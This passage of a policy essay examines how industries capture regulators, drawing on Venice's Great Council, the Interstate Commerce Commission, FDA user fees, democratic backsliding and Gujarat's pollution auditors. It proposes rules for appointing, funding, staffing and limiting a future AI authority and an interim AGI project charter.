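The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *I* be an industry's political influence, measured by what it would cost to build again from nothing. Each year this influence brings in rents worth *yI*, such as the extra profit from a weaker test. The industry spends a share *s* of those rents on more influence. Meanwhile, elections, exposure and staff turnover remove a share *k* of what it already has, because friendly legislators lose their seats and friendly officials retire. Next year's influence is therefore

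*I* + *syI* − *kI* = *I*(1 + *sy* − *k*),

so influence grows at a yearly rate of *sy* − *k*. In the table, the industry always spends 30 per cent of its rents on influence (*s* = 0.3).

| Yearly rents per unit of influence (*y*) | Share removed each year (*k*) | Yearly growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 per cent | Doubles in about 14 years |
| 1 | 0.1 | 20 per cent | Doubles in about 4 years |
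| 0.5 | 0.2 | −5 per cent | Halves in 13 to 14 years |

Doubling the rents makes influence grow four times as fast, because the brakes remove no more than before. It also makes a single setback less useful. Suppose a scandal wipes out half of the industry's influence. The industry needs 14 years to recover with the lower rents, but less than one presidential term with the higher ones. With the lower rents, a lasting rise in *k* from 0.1 to 0.2 does more good than the scandal, because it turns growth into decline.

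An industry can also use its influence to weaken the brakes, for instance by getting an auditor's budget cut. Suppose *k* = 0.2 − 0.001*I* and *y* = 0.5. When *I* is 50, influence stays constant. At 40 it shrinks by 1 per cent a year, at 60 it grows by 1 per cent, and at 100 it grows by 5 per cent. Two countries with identical laws could drift in opposite directions if one started just below 50 and the other just above, and the difference would be too small to notice for years.

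Real influence can't grow like this forever. Industries probably win the easiest favours first, so *y* falls over time. Growth in the first row of the table stops once *y* drops to one third. Rival industries also spend money blocking one another. Voters may react when an industry's influence becomes conspicuous, as some did to AI money in 2026. In that case, *k* would rise with *I* instead of falling.

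The model also leaves out sudden reform. In 1907 Congress banned corporations from giving money directly to federal candidates. In the 1930s it separated investment banks from commercial ones and broke up pyramids of utility companies. Zingales thinks these and other reforms tamed the political power of American business, although they took about four decades.

### How Venice closed its Great Council

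*International Trade and Institutional Change* (Puga and Trefler, 2014) describes how trade first made the rulers of Venice more accountable and later made them less so. Venetians in principle elected the city's head, the doge, but every doge from 810 to 1032 was related to another doge. Growing trade with the eastern Mediterranean then made many merchants rich. They prevailed in 1032, after a revolt against a doge who had given his brothers the best posts in the church, and a silk merchant replaced him. From then on, doges could no longer appoint their successors and had to abide by the decisions of two judges.

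In 1172 a crowd murdered another doge after a disastrous naval expedition, and the leading merchants set up an elected parliament, the Great Council. It chose six councillors whom the doge had to consult, and by 1192 he could do almost nothing without approval.

A contract called the *colleganza* helped newcomers rise. Typically, an investor put up all the money for a voyage and took 75 per cent of the profit, while a travelling merchant with no capital took the other 25 per cent. Some of these merchants grew rich and entered politics. Between the 1260s and the 1290s, 47 of the 162 families on the Great Council lost all their seats, and 50 new families came to hold 13 per cent of the seats.

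The older families wanted to stop this. Four motions to secure their control failed between 1286 and 1296, but one passed in February 1297. Anyone who had sat on the council in the previous four years could keep his seat with only 12 of the 40 votes in a smaller body that the old families controlled. Newcomers found it much harder to get in, and further measures in 1298, 1300 and 1307 made it harder still. In 1319 the council stopped electing new members, and in 1323 it made membership hereditary.

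The closure took 26 years. During part of that time, the council grew from about 415 members to about 950, because the old families admitted others who might have led a revolt against them. Anyone who looked only at the council's size would have thought Venice was becoming more representative. Some of those left out plotted or rebelled in 1300 and 1310. After the 1310 revolt, the government created the Council of Ten, a security body that did not answer to the Great Council and soon had its own police.

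The nobles then used their political power to take over the best trade. During the 1320s they gained the exclusive right to bid for voyages by state-owned galleys, which carried the most valuable goods. A law of 1324 also barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth. Commoners took part in 51 per cent of the surviving *colleganza* contracts from 1241 to 1261, 27 per cent of those from 1310 to 1323, and only one of the 34 from 1324 to 1342. By 1500 a single family often held every share in a galley, and in letters from 1506 a merchant described how the galley operators fixed prices together.

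Puga and Trefler's figures provide a rough measure of *k*. Before the closure, about 1.2 per cent of the council's families dropped out each year. Afterwards, the rate was 0.14 per cent, roughly a ninth as high, which means the most influential families had almost stopped the turnover that used to remove their influence.

The evidence has gaps, since no *colleganza* contracts survive from 1262 to 1309, and some historians think personal feuds caused the revolts. Venice also remained independent until 1797, so a closed elite did not quickly ruin the state, but the elite did stay closed. In the 1400s, noble families financed the galleys through marriage alliances, and the families at the centre of these alliances all came from the quarter with the most seats before 1297.

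### The rise and end of the Interstate Commerce Commission

A regulator can gradually come to favour an industry without anyone deciding that it should, whereas the Venetian nobles had to vote to close their council. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a regulatory commission's typical life cycle. Public anger about an abuse eventually produces a law. The young commission is keen but inexperienced, and its opponents are well organised. The public then assumes that the commission is dealing with the problem and loses interest, while the industry keeps sending lawyers to every hearing. The commissioners become cautious and want good relations with the firms. In old age, the commission mostly protects the firms it already knows.

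In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson argued that groups are slow to organise but rarely disband, so a stable country accumulates lobbies. He thought that Germany and Japan grew quickly after 1945 partly because dictatorship and defeat had destroyed many of their lobbies. But both countries were also rebuilding after the war, so the effect of losing the lobbies is hard to isolate.

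The Interstate Commerce Commission went through most of Bernstein's stages, though not strictly in order. Congress created it in 1887 after farmers and merchants complained about railroad charges. Ten years later, the Supreme Court held that it had no power to set rates. Congress gave it that power in 1906, and in the following years the commission refused large rate increases that the railroads wanted. Richard Olney's prediction that it would adopt the railroads' view was wrong for at least this period.

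The commission had protected customers from high prices, but a 1920 law also required it to help the railroads earn a fair return and let it set minimum rates as well as maximum ones. When trucks began to take business from the railroads, the railroads and the commission both wanted Congress to regulate trucking, and in 1935 it did. Existing trucking firms could keep their routes, but a new firm had to show that the public needed its service, and existing firms could object. In 1948, Congress exempted joint rate-setting from antitrust law over President Truman's veto.

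Trucking firms now profited from limits on competition and had reason to defend them. A permit for a good route could sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars, although it was only permission to compete. When courts ruled in the 1950s that truckers needed no permit to carry dressed poultry, the price of carrying it fell by about a third. The railroads, which the commission supposedly served, did much worse. The commission was slow to let them cut prices or close little-used lines, and several were bankrupt by the 1970s. A claim that the commission was captured is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the industry and the period.

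By the 1970s, economists had been documenting the cost of the permits for years, and inflation had made high prices a political issue. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on trucking, and President Carter appointed commissioners who favoured competition. They began to grant permits more freely, which made existing permits less valuable and gave their owners less reason to fight reform. In 1980 Congress opened trucking and the railroads to much more competition, over the objections of the main trucking association and the drivers' union. Permits soon lost nearly all their value. At the end of 1995, Congress abolished the commission and gave its remaining work to a smaller board.

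In the model's terms, the reformers succeeded by cutting *y*. They did not have to outspend the trucking lobby once its members had few rents left to protect. But trucking firms had been protected for 45 years by then, and an AI authority could make irreversible decisions in far less time.

### When elected leaders loosen the checks themselves

Accountability can also decay without pressure from industry. Bermeo (2016) argues in *On Democratic Backsliding* that open-ended coups and blatant election-day fraud have become less common since the Cold War, while "executive aggrandizement" has become more common. In this process, an elected leader weakens the checks on his power one after another, often through parliament, the courts or a referendum. People find this hard to oppose because democratic institutions have approved each step.

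Hungary's government, for example, lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. This apparently administrative change removed about a tenth of the country's judges, including many senior ones. The EU's highest court ruled against it in November 2012, but by then other people held many of the senior posts.

*The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021) compares sixteen countries and finds that gradual abuses divide and disorient the opposition. Some opponents want to fight immediately, while others would rather save their strength for something worse. Political polarisation and control of the legislature also help the leader committing the abuses.

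The model of voters who notice only some abuses shows how such steps could add up for an AI authority. Suppose voters notice 75 per cent of abuses, so they must tolerate a rent of 17.5. The government then takes six lawful steps over several years, such as classifying some test results, shortening the director's term and moving briefings to the president's office. Each step cuts the remaining chance that voters notice an abuse by a tenth. After six steps, they notice only 40 per cent, and the rent they must tolerate is about 32. No single step raises it by more than 3, so the opposition never has an obvious reason to resist.

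Researchers who measure democracy have to decide when a series of small changes counts as a decline. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) look for yearly falls of more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 based on expert ratings. They generally count a country as "autocratizing", or becoming less democratic, only when these falls add up to more than 0.1. A country that lost 0.02 a year would not qualify until the sixth year.

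By this measure, 44 countries were autocratizing at the end of 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. They were home to 41 per cent of the world's people. Governments in 32 of them had censored the media, and 30 had repressed civil society groups, which are the most likely to notice further moves toward autocracy. Of the ten countries new to the list, six are in Europe and North America, according to the V-Dem Institute, which publishes the report.

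Nord and colleagues found that the United States, one of the six, declined as far in one year as other autocratizing countries typically had in about a decade. The measure of Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, although elections did not deteriorate. This matters for a national AI authority because a congressional committee is the body most likely to demand the file in the hospital case.

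These scores rest on experts' judgements, and experts who read constantly about democratic decline may start to see more of it. Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little evidence of a global decline when they used more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections. But these measures can miss early decline, since a leader can remove many checks before he loses or cancels an election.

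Decline is often reversible. Bermeo thinks today's forms of backsliding are easier to undo than the coups of the past. *Democracy in Trouble* compares countries where elected leaders dismantled democracy with similar ones where they tried and failed. Democracy survived where those leaders made serious mistakes that cost them office. This is only partly comforting, because citizens cannot count on their leaders to make such mistakes.

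### Whether AI speeds up the loop

AI could change every term in the model of influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that replace workers with AI to use their growing wealth to win support for replacing more, which would make them wealthier still. They also warn that prosperity could hide people's loss of influence, because people might have more money every year even as their share of influence over the economy shrinks.

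How much money AI companies can spend on politics depends on how much competition they face. Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, contrasts a market of many small providers and open-source models with one where a few companies buy up potential rivals and take most of the profit. In the first market, even a company with large revenues might have little left to spend on influence. Timcke fears the second, but supports this concern with argument, not measurement.

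AI also makes persuasion cheaper. In January 2024, an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November instead of using it in the primary. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show that anyone can now make such calls for very little money, while finding the culprit and correcting the message still takes people and time.

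A conversation may persuade people better than a recording. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The participants had agreed to take part, but a campaign must first get voters to talk to its chatbot.

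The same tools can flood an agency. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that a million reasonable comments could overwhelm officials even if none broke a rule. Checking every sender's identity would not solve the problem. Officials can also no longer assume, as they have tended to, that a careful letter came from someone who cared enough to spend an evening writing it.

Officials could use AI to read public comments and write rules faster, but faster rulemaking may favour groups that are already organised. Suppose each new rule adds 5 per cent to an industry's influence. If a rule takes three years, four rules in 12 years add about 22 per cent. If AI cuts the time to one year, 12 rules add about 80 per cent. Voters have only three presidential elections in which to react in either case.

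AI could also strengthen checks on authority. In 2016 Brazilian volunteers built a program called Rosie that checked lawmakers' expense claims and posted suspicious ones on social media. Rosie made doubtful restaurant bills much easier to find, but someone in the legislature still had to demand the money back. Newer models can read far more complicated records than receipts. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about the dangers, accept that lower costs may also make new kinds of institution possible.

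On this simple view, if AI helped both sides equally, it would speed up whatever was already happening. In the first row of the table, each year's spending adds 15 per cent to the industry's influence, and the brakes remove 10 per cent. If AI doubles both figures, influence grows by 10 per cent a year instead of 5. Where the brakes were already stronger, doubling both makes influence shrink twice as fast. This suggests that a country would do better to strengthen its checks before AI tools spread than to rely on the tools to repair them.

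AI is also likely to help companies that lobby more than it helps auditors. A company can use AI for lobbying without anyone's permission, but an auditor still needs the authority's records and may have to rent the model from a developer the authority regulates.

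## Rules for appointing, funding and renewing an AI authority

A legislature has its best chance to build in safeguards when it creates an AI authority, before officials and licensed firms have an arrangement to defend. The founding law can settle who appoints the authority's leaders, who funds it, what its officials must publish and when their powers end.

### Choosing and removing the leaders

Congress has often put an agency under a board whose members' terms end in different years, so that no single president can choose its whole leadership. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). If everyone finishes a full term, a seat opens about every 17 months, and a new president has to wait almost three years to have appointed a majority. With ten-year terms, he would normally fill only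 two seats in four years.

Staggered terms work only if members can finish them. President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. Since the *Slaughter* ruling, a president can probably replace the whole board of such an agency as fast as the Senate confirms nominees.

Congress has also usually limited the president's party to a bare majority of the seats. Members from the other party lose most votes, but they see the same files as the majority, and The Bulwark describes them as a built-in monitoring system that can alert the public. In the hospital case, one such member could have published a dissent when the board approved the model. A president can get around party balance by leaving the opposing seats empty or by filling them with nominal independents who agree with him.

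Voting rules can prevent an AI board from acting when seats are empty. Suppose a five-member board needs four votes to grant a licence, and the president dismisses the two members who oppose him. The remaining three cannot grant one, though they could if the law required only two thirds of the members present. The Congressional Research Service notes that a supermajority rule on a board balanced between parties forces the majority to win over someone from the other party, but warns that the agency may then act slowly or not at all.

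A quorum rule, which sets how many members must be present for a board to act, also lets the Senate halt an agency by refusing to confirm nominees, but a president who dislikes regulation may welcome this. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had dismissed a member and left it without a quorum. An AI authority without a quorum could not issue licences, so new models would stay off the market if developers needed a licence before release. If developers could instead release anything the board had not forbidden, the loss of a quorum would amount to deregulation.

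Courts may also strike down part of the design. According to a post on the legal blog Notice & Comment, Congress usually combined staggered terms and party balance with protection from dismissal, which raises the question of whether Congress would have wanted the agencies to keep their powers without that protection. A new law could settle this in advance, for example by providing that if a court voids the voting rule, the board may still inspect models but may no longer grant exemptions.

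Some countries divide the power to appoint. Italy's president, parliament and senior judges each choose five of the fifteen members of its constitutional court, so none of them can pack it alone. Parliament has sometimes left seats empty for more than a year because no candidate could win enough votes. The United States could not fully copy this arrangement for an AI authority, because the Constitution does not let Congress appoint officials who exercise executive power.

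Where a president controls the regulator, Congress can let other people enforce the law. *Congress Must Stand Up to the Supreme Court's Attacks on Independent Agencies* (2025) proposes that workers and consumers should be able to sue under laws that only an agency can now enforce. The model is American employment law, under which a worker takes a discrimination claim to an agency first and can then go to court. Under such a rule, the families in the hospital case could sue the developer even if the authority chose not to act, and the lawsuit might force the developer to hand over its test results.

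### Who pays

An authority can get its money from the legislature, from the firms it regulates or from an endowment. Annual appropriations keep it answerable to elected politicians, but they also let a legislator who depends on the industry's donations quietly underfund it. Fees from developers would remove that threat but make the authority financially dependent on the firms it regulates.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a long-running test of this trade-off. Until 1992 taxpayers alone paid for its reviews of new drugs, and critics complained that the reviews took too long. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year let the agency charge drug companies in return for quicker decisions. The fee for an application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency physicians. The agency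 used the money to hire reviewers and promised to decide on 90 per cent of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs.

Drug approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, attributes about two thirds of the fall to the fee laws. Most of the effect came in the first five years.

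A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn suggested that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline more often turned out to be dangerous. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected figures Carpenter issued after the agency found mistakes in the data. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 per cent (roughly 13 drugs) later received the most severe safety warning or left the market, compared with 5 per cent (roughly 11) of 226 other drugs. With numbers this small, a few disputed cases matter a great deal. The uncorrected version had put the second figure at 3 per cent, or about seven drugs.

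Some drugs may also reach the deadline because they are hard to judge, so the deadline may not be what causes their safety problems. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tried to allow for this by comparing similar drugs. They again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that the bunched approvals had more safety problems. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that officials were cutting short the last stage of a review, when they settle a drug's warnings. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant once they cleaned the data and added obvious missing factors. Nardinelli had an interest in the answer as an FDA economist, but anyone can check the data.

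Even if Carpenter was right about the deadlines, the fees may have done more good than harm. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. A later paper by Philipson values the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the loss at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, so the lowest estimate of the gain exceeds the highest estimate of the loss.

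The case for speed is weaker for AI than for drugs. A regulator can withdraw a bad drug, but nobody can recall published model weights. Most people harmed by a drug chose to take it, while the patients in the hospital case never used the model. Carpenter and colleagues' explanation for hasty approvals would also apply to AI. Everyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, and the penalty comes quickly, but a poor decision may take years to show and may never hurt the agency's budget. An AI authority could collect the fees without accepting the deadlines, or could let its evaluators pause a deadline when they find a serious problem.

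The way Congress renews the fees is more worrying for accountability than the fees themselves. The law lapses every five years unless Congress extends it. Before each renewal, the FDA writes a "commitment letter" listing what it will do in return for the next round of fees. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* counts six fee packages since 1992 and describes a more cooperative relationship between the agency and the industry. By 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA planned to spend on reviewing new drugs, so the agency depended heavily on renewal. The review for emergency physicians adds that the fees give Congress less reason to fund the agency itself. This can become the kind of dependence that Lessig describes, even without bribery.

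An AI authority would depend on far fewer firms. If eight developers paid equal shares of its budget, it would lose an eighth of that budget when one stopped applying. The legislature could reduce the firms' leverage by fixing a levy in law, such as a share of each firm's spending on computing power. The treasury would collect the levy whatever the authority decided, and the firms would have no part in setting the authority's goals.

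Critics of industry fees sometimes compare them with generous public funding that is unavailable. *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?* (2025) argues for industry fees in food safety because the FDA's food programme had just lost 89 employees and Congress was unlikely to provide more money. The US centre that tests AI models is in a similar position, with funding of $10 million a year. An underfunded authority has to borrow computers and experts from developers, which may compromise it more than charging them fees would.

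An endowment would make the authority financially independent of both legislators and developers. A fund of $1 billion that earned 4 per cent a year would yield $40 million, four times the testing centre's budget. But the legislature would lose one of its main ways of punishing a careless authority, and the income might not keep up with the cost of testing. The fund would also have to avoid AI shares, because investing in an ordinary stock-market index would give the authority a stake in the firms it regulates.

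Funding from outside the annual budget can also be cut. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, and Congress cut the cap by nearly half the following year.

### Hiring people who know the field

Wei and colleagues put building government expertise near the top of their recommendations for guarding against capture. They suggest full funding for the institute that houses the testing centre, public investment in AI computing, and better salaries and careers for regulators. They call these ideas preliminary. The evidence comes from interviews and research on other industries, since nobody has tested the ideas on an AI regulator.

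Low pay makes hiring harder, because the general US federal scale stops a little below $200,000 and leading AI companies pay several times that. Congress has let the Securities and Exchange Commission use a higher scale, and it could do the same for an AI authority. In the earlier model of an official with a job waiting, each extra 10 in salary lowers the rent that voters must tolerate by 8, so better pay also makes the threat of dismissal more effective.

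A cooling-off period, which makes former officials wait before they join a regulated firm, addresses the same problem by making the industry job worth less to them. In that model, an industry job worth 100 adds 16 to the tolerable rent. If the official has to wait one full term, the job is worth only 80 to her when she leaves, and the addition falls to 12.8. Delay alone therefore has little effect. A cooling-off period works better if her contacts and knowledge go out of date while she waits, as they would quickly in AI. If that halves what the firm will pay, the job is worth 40 and the addition falls to 6.4.

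The same rule discourages some people from joining the authority. A specialist who expects to work in industry later would count the lost 60 against taking the post, while someone who planned to stay in government for good would lose nothing. The rule might favor people committed to government work, or people no laboratory wants to hire. A government can reduce the loss by paying officials during the waiting period. Firms can get around the rule by hiring a former official as a consultant or by promising her a job that starts when the ban ends.

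Bans on holding shares in regulated firms are easier to justify, because an evaluator should not profit from approving a model. But many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them and were partly paid in shares, which they may not be able to sell while the company is private. They could keep the shares and stay out of decisions about their old employer, but the authority may then run short of staff. For example, if six of its twelve specialists in cyberattacks came from the developer whose model is under review, only the other six can work on it.

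One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that government ethics offices check conflicts of interest less rigorously in AI than in older fields, because their staff do not know the industry or its kinds of jobs. Wei and colleagues suggest giving these offices more money and specialist training. They also accept that limits on moving between government and industry must still let regulators learn what the industry is doing.

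Staff also need some protection if they are to report bad news. Caputo notes that a February 2026 rule created a class of career posts in the US government whose holders have no right to appeal dismissal. AI evaluators could fall into that class.

No rule deals well with officials who come to see things as the industry does. Many of the interviewed experts thought targeted remedies for this were largely hopeless. Wei and colleagues mention hiring people from varied backgrounds and teaching officials to recognise the problem. Both are cheap, but there is little evidence that either works.

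### What the authority must publish

Most of the same experts doubted that transparency would be enough to curb the industry's influence. One thought that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly, and another had been to dinners that stretched the limits on gifts as far as possible. A third was more hopeful, citing American laws on lobbying and foreign agents as disclosure rules that the government enforces strictly.

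Disclosure at least makes it possible to prove that something went wrong. Researchers could count the European Commission's meetings with the AI industry because senior officials have to register them. They could not show why the EU's code of practice on AI changed between its published drafts, because much of what the companies asked for was not public. An AI authority could publish each request it receives next to the draft that followed. If a developer asked for shorter tests in March and the April draft included them, a journalist could quickly find the connection.

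A policy executive at a think tank in the EU told Wei and colleagues that the most important stage of policymaking may come before anyone has drafted a law, because that is when officials decide what the problem is. Meeting records that begin with the first formal draft would leave this stage out. Wei and colleagues want groups outside the industry to have more access at this stage, but warn that long consultations could make policy lag behind the technology.

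Officials can evade these rules by making decisions over the telephone or by writing reasons that explain very little. Secrecy is the simplest way to evade them, and an AI authority will often have a good excuse for it. The law could require a public index that lists every secret file by date, subject and length without revealing its contents. In the hospital case, the index would show the families that evaluators wrote a forty-page report on cyberattacks a week before the approval, so they would know what to ask for.

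American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a further record, a dossier on each AI system they rely on, covering its purpose, test results, monitoring and version changes. If an update changed how an agency applied a rule, the agency would have to treat it as a change to the rule itself and follow the usual public procedure. An AI authority would probably use AI to test AI. A new version of its testing software could then loosen its standards without any official deciding to do so, and Caputo's procedure would make that change public.

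### When powers run out

An expiry clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which shifts the burden of acting from the law's opponents to its supporters. Opponents of a permanent American AI authority need both houses of Congress and the president to abolish it, or two thirds of both houses if he vetoes the bill. If the authority's powers expire after five years, its supporters need both houses and the president to keep them. An expiry date can partly replace the control over agency leaders that Congress lost in *Slaughter*, because a president who abuses the authority risks losing it.

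An expiry clause also helps anyone who wants no regulation at all. A group with the support of 41 senators can usually block a new law, and with an expiry clause it could also end an existing one by blocking its renewal. The threat alone might be enough to win concessions, just as each new round of drug fees gives companies another chance to bargain.

More often, legislatures renew such laws out of habit. Colorado passed the first general law of this kind for state agencies in 1976, and about 35 other states soon followed. Reviews took a lot of work, and the agencies that closed were mostly minor, so several states later dropped the idea.

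Suppose an AI authority comes up for renewal four times in twenty years. If legislators look closely, they might renew a good authority 95 per cent of the time and a captured one 60 per cent of the time. The good one then has an 81 per cent chance of lasting twenty years, and the captured one 13 per cent. If legislators renew either kind 98 per cent of the time, both have a 92 per cent chance, and the expiry date makes almost no difference. A review helps only if it gives legislators evidence that helps them tell a captured authority from a good one, such as an outside report due some months before the vote.

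Medical regulation shows how much the default matters. Several countries grant some treatments early approval on the condition that the company gathers more evidence. In the EU, companies were late or departed from what they had promised in more than a third of these approvals, according to *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval*. The approvals generally continued. American officials also struggled to withdraw midodrine, a blood-pressure drug of doubtful benefit, because doctors and patients appealed to keep it.

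In Japan, conditional approval of regenerative treatments such as cell therapies expires unless the company wins full approval by a deadline. The company therefore has to produce the evidence, and officials do not have to withdraw a treatment that people want. Officials can still extend the deadline. Japan conditionally approved HeartSheet, a heart treatment, for five years in 2015 and later added three more. In 2024 an expert panel declined to recommend full approval.

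An AI authority's powers could have different defaults for renewal. Licences and exemptions could expire unless the developer shows that the model is still safe, because the developer has the evidence and a motive to seek renewal. Emergency powers could also expire, since officials who want to keep them will probably ask for an extension. The basic duty to inspect could continue by default, because the people it protects are poorly organised and would be the least likely to turn up at a renewal hearing.

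### An interim charter for the first AGI project

MacAskill and Hadshar propose a temporary charter for the first AGI project, which its members would have to renegotiate after a set number of years. They reason that the project might become a world government, that nobody yet knows how to design one, and that people will do it better after more thought and with help from AI. They argue that the danger of the project becoming a world government makes a temporary charter more attractive, but don't claim that it is the best plan all things considered.

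Until the renegotiation, each member country would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens or raising children with robots. If each country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much power per person as the United States. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations change, which is another reason to make them temporary. The commenter Ebenezer Dukakis pointed out that fixed shares would not stop a fast-growing faction from taking over a member country from within.

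Their precedent is Intelsat, the international body that ran the first global network of communications satellites. Its members signed an interim agreement in 1964 that gave the American company Comsat 61 per cent of the votes. In 1973 they replaced it with a permanent agreement that capped any member's vote on the board at 40 per cent, and the United States gave up its majority without a war or a crisis.

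But the United States also needed partners, because a satellite link to France works only if the French run the other end. The members of an AGI project might not have that leverage over its leading country. If the project had become as powerful as MacAskill and Hadshar fear, whoever controlled its systems could ignore the date and carry on.

An interim charter therefore needs a mechanism that takes effect even if the strongest member refuses to renegotiate. For example, member countries could each host part of the computing power and hold separate cryptographic keys that the project needs to keep running after the charter expires. That would give them some of the leverage France had over Intelsat, as long as the project could not replace their data centres or break their keys.

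### Limits on what the authority may do

A narrow mandate makes it harder for an authority to expand its powers gradually, and gives everyone a standard for judging the authority. A law might let the authority test models above some level of computing power for a short list of dangers, and require a new law for anything else. American courts would probably enforce such limits strictly. As Caputo explains, the Supreme Court now wants Congress to authorise major policies clearly, and judges stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law in 2024.

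Narrow wording in AI laws goes out of date quickly, so legislators are tempted to let officials adjust it. The Sanders and Casar bill would have the department's secretary revise the bill's computing threshold every year. A secretary could use that power to keep up with better algorithms, or to exempt a favoured firm by setting the threshold just above its next model. The bill would also give the department a single head, so rules about boards and votes could not restrain the decision.

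If a board runs the authority, the law can require more votes for some decisions than for others. Suppose each of five members has a 30 per cent chance of siding with the industry against the public, independently of the rest. If licensing a dangerous model takes three votes, the industry wins 16 per cent of the time. If it takes four, the industry wins 3 per cent of the time. But if taking a model off the market also requires four votes, any two members who side with the industry can block it, and there is a 47 per cent chance that at least two will. A supermajority is therefore safer for granting licences, exemptions or new powers, and an ordinary majority is safer for stopping a model. If one president has chosen all five members, they are likely to vote together, and the supermajority rule protects the public much less.

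Few recent AI proposals specify both votes and an expiry date. MacAskill and Hadshar's note does, but it leaves out funding, staff and records. Most of the rules in the table come from older institutions.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Common way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered terms | One leader chooses the whole board | Dismissing members early |
| Party balance, with votes counted by seats | A majority acts alone and unobserved | Appointing nominal independents |
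| A levy fixed in law | Budget cuts that donors want, or dependence on fees that firms negotiate | Lobbying to lower the rate |
| Better pay and in-house experts | Reliance on developers' staff and information | Developers outbid the government |
| Cooling-off periods and bans on holdings | Leniency in the hope of a job or a profit | Consulting work and delayed job offers |
| Published meetings, requests and drafts | Influence that nobody can prove | Informal dinners and telephone calls |
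| Written reasons and an index of secret files | Citizens do not know what to ask about | Vague reasons and vague index entries |
| Licences and emergency powers that expire | Temporary favours and powers become permanent | Routine renewal |
| An interim charter | Founders of a powerful project keep control for good | Ignoring the date |
| A narrow mandate, with supermajorities for licences and new powers | Powers grow, or exemptions multiply, by small steps | Adjusting thresholds and definitions |

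## Outside checks: auditors, public advocates, citizens' assemblies and divided power

Officials can get around most of the rules in an AI authority's founding law if nobody outside the authority checks on them. Auditors, lawyers for the public, courts and citizens drawn by lot could do some of that checking. But they need money and information, and whoever supplies these may gain power over them.

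### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards on paper. For example, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for filing a false report.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 factories over two years. The researchers chose about half the factories by lottery, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditors from a central fund. The flat fee was 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the 24,000 that other factories reported paying. Engineers from independent colleges then went back unannounced and repeated a fifth of the readings. In the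 second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, and that 73 per cent had levels between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. The usual fee was less than the cost of a proper audit, so many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

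The new rules made auditors 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms. Factories, especially the dirtiest ones, also cut their pollution. Some false reporting continued, with auditors putting 39 per cent of the particle readings just under the limit, while the engineers found 14 per cent there.

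Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment can't separate the effect of each one. They argue that the changes depend on one another, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why. An auditor gains *B* from a false report, mostly in future business. A re-check exposes her with probability *q*, and exposure costs her *L* in lost work. She tells the truth if her expected loss, *qL*, is greater than *B*. In the table, *L* is 100.

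| Arrangement | Gain from a false report (*B*) | Expected loss (*qL*) | Honest report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm picks the auditor, 2 per cent chance of exposure | 50 | 2 | No |
| Firm picks the auditor, 20 per cent chance | 50 | 20 | No |
| Lottery picks the auditor, 2 per cent chance | 10 | 2 | No |
| Lottery picks the auditor, 20 per cent chance | 10 | 20 | Yes |

The regulator in Gujarat also acted on the information it had. In the year before the experiment, it cut off utilities to about one factory in ten, so factories had a reason to clean up once they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports.

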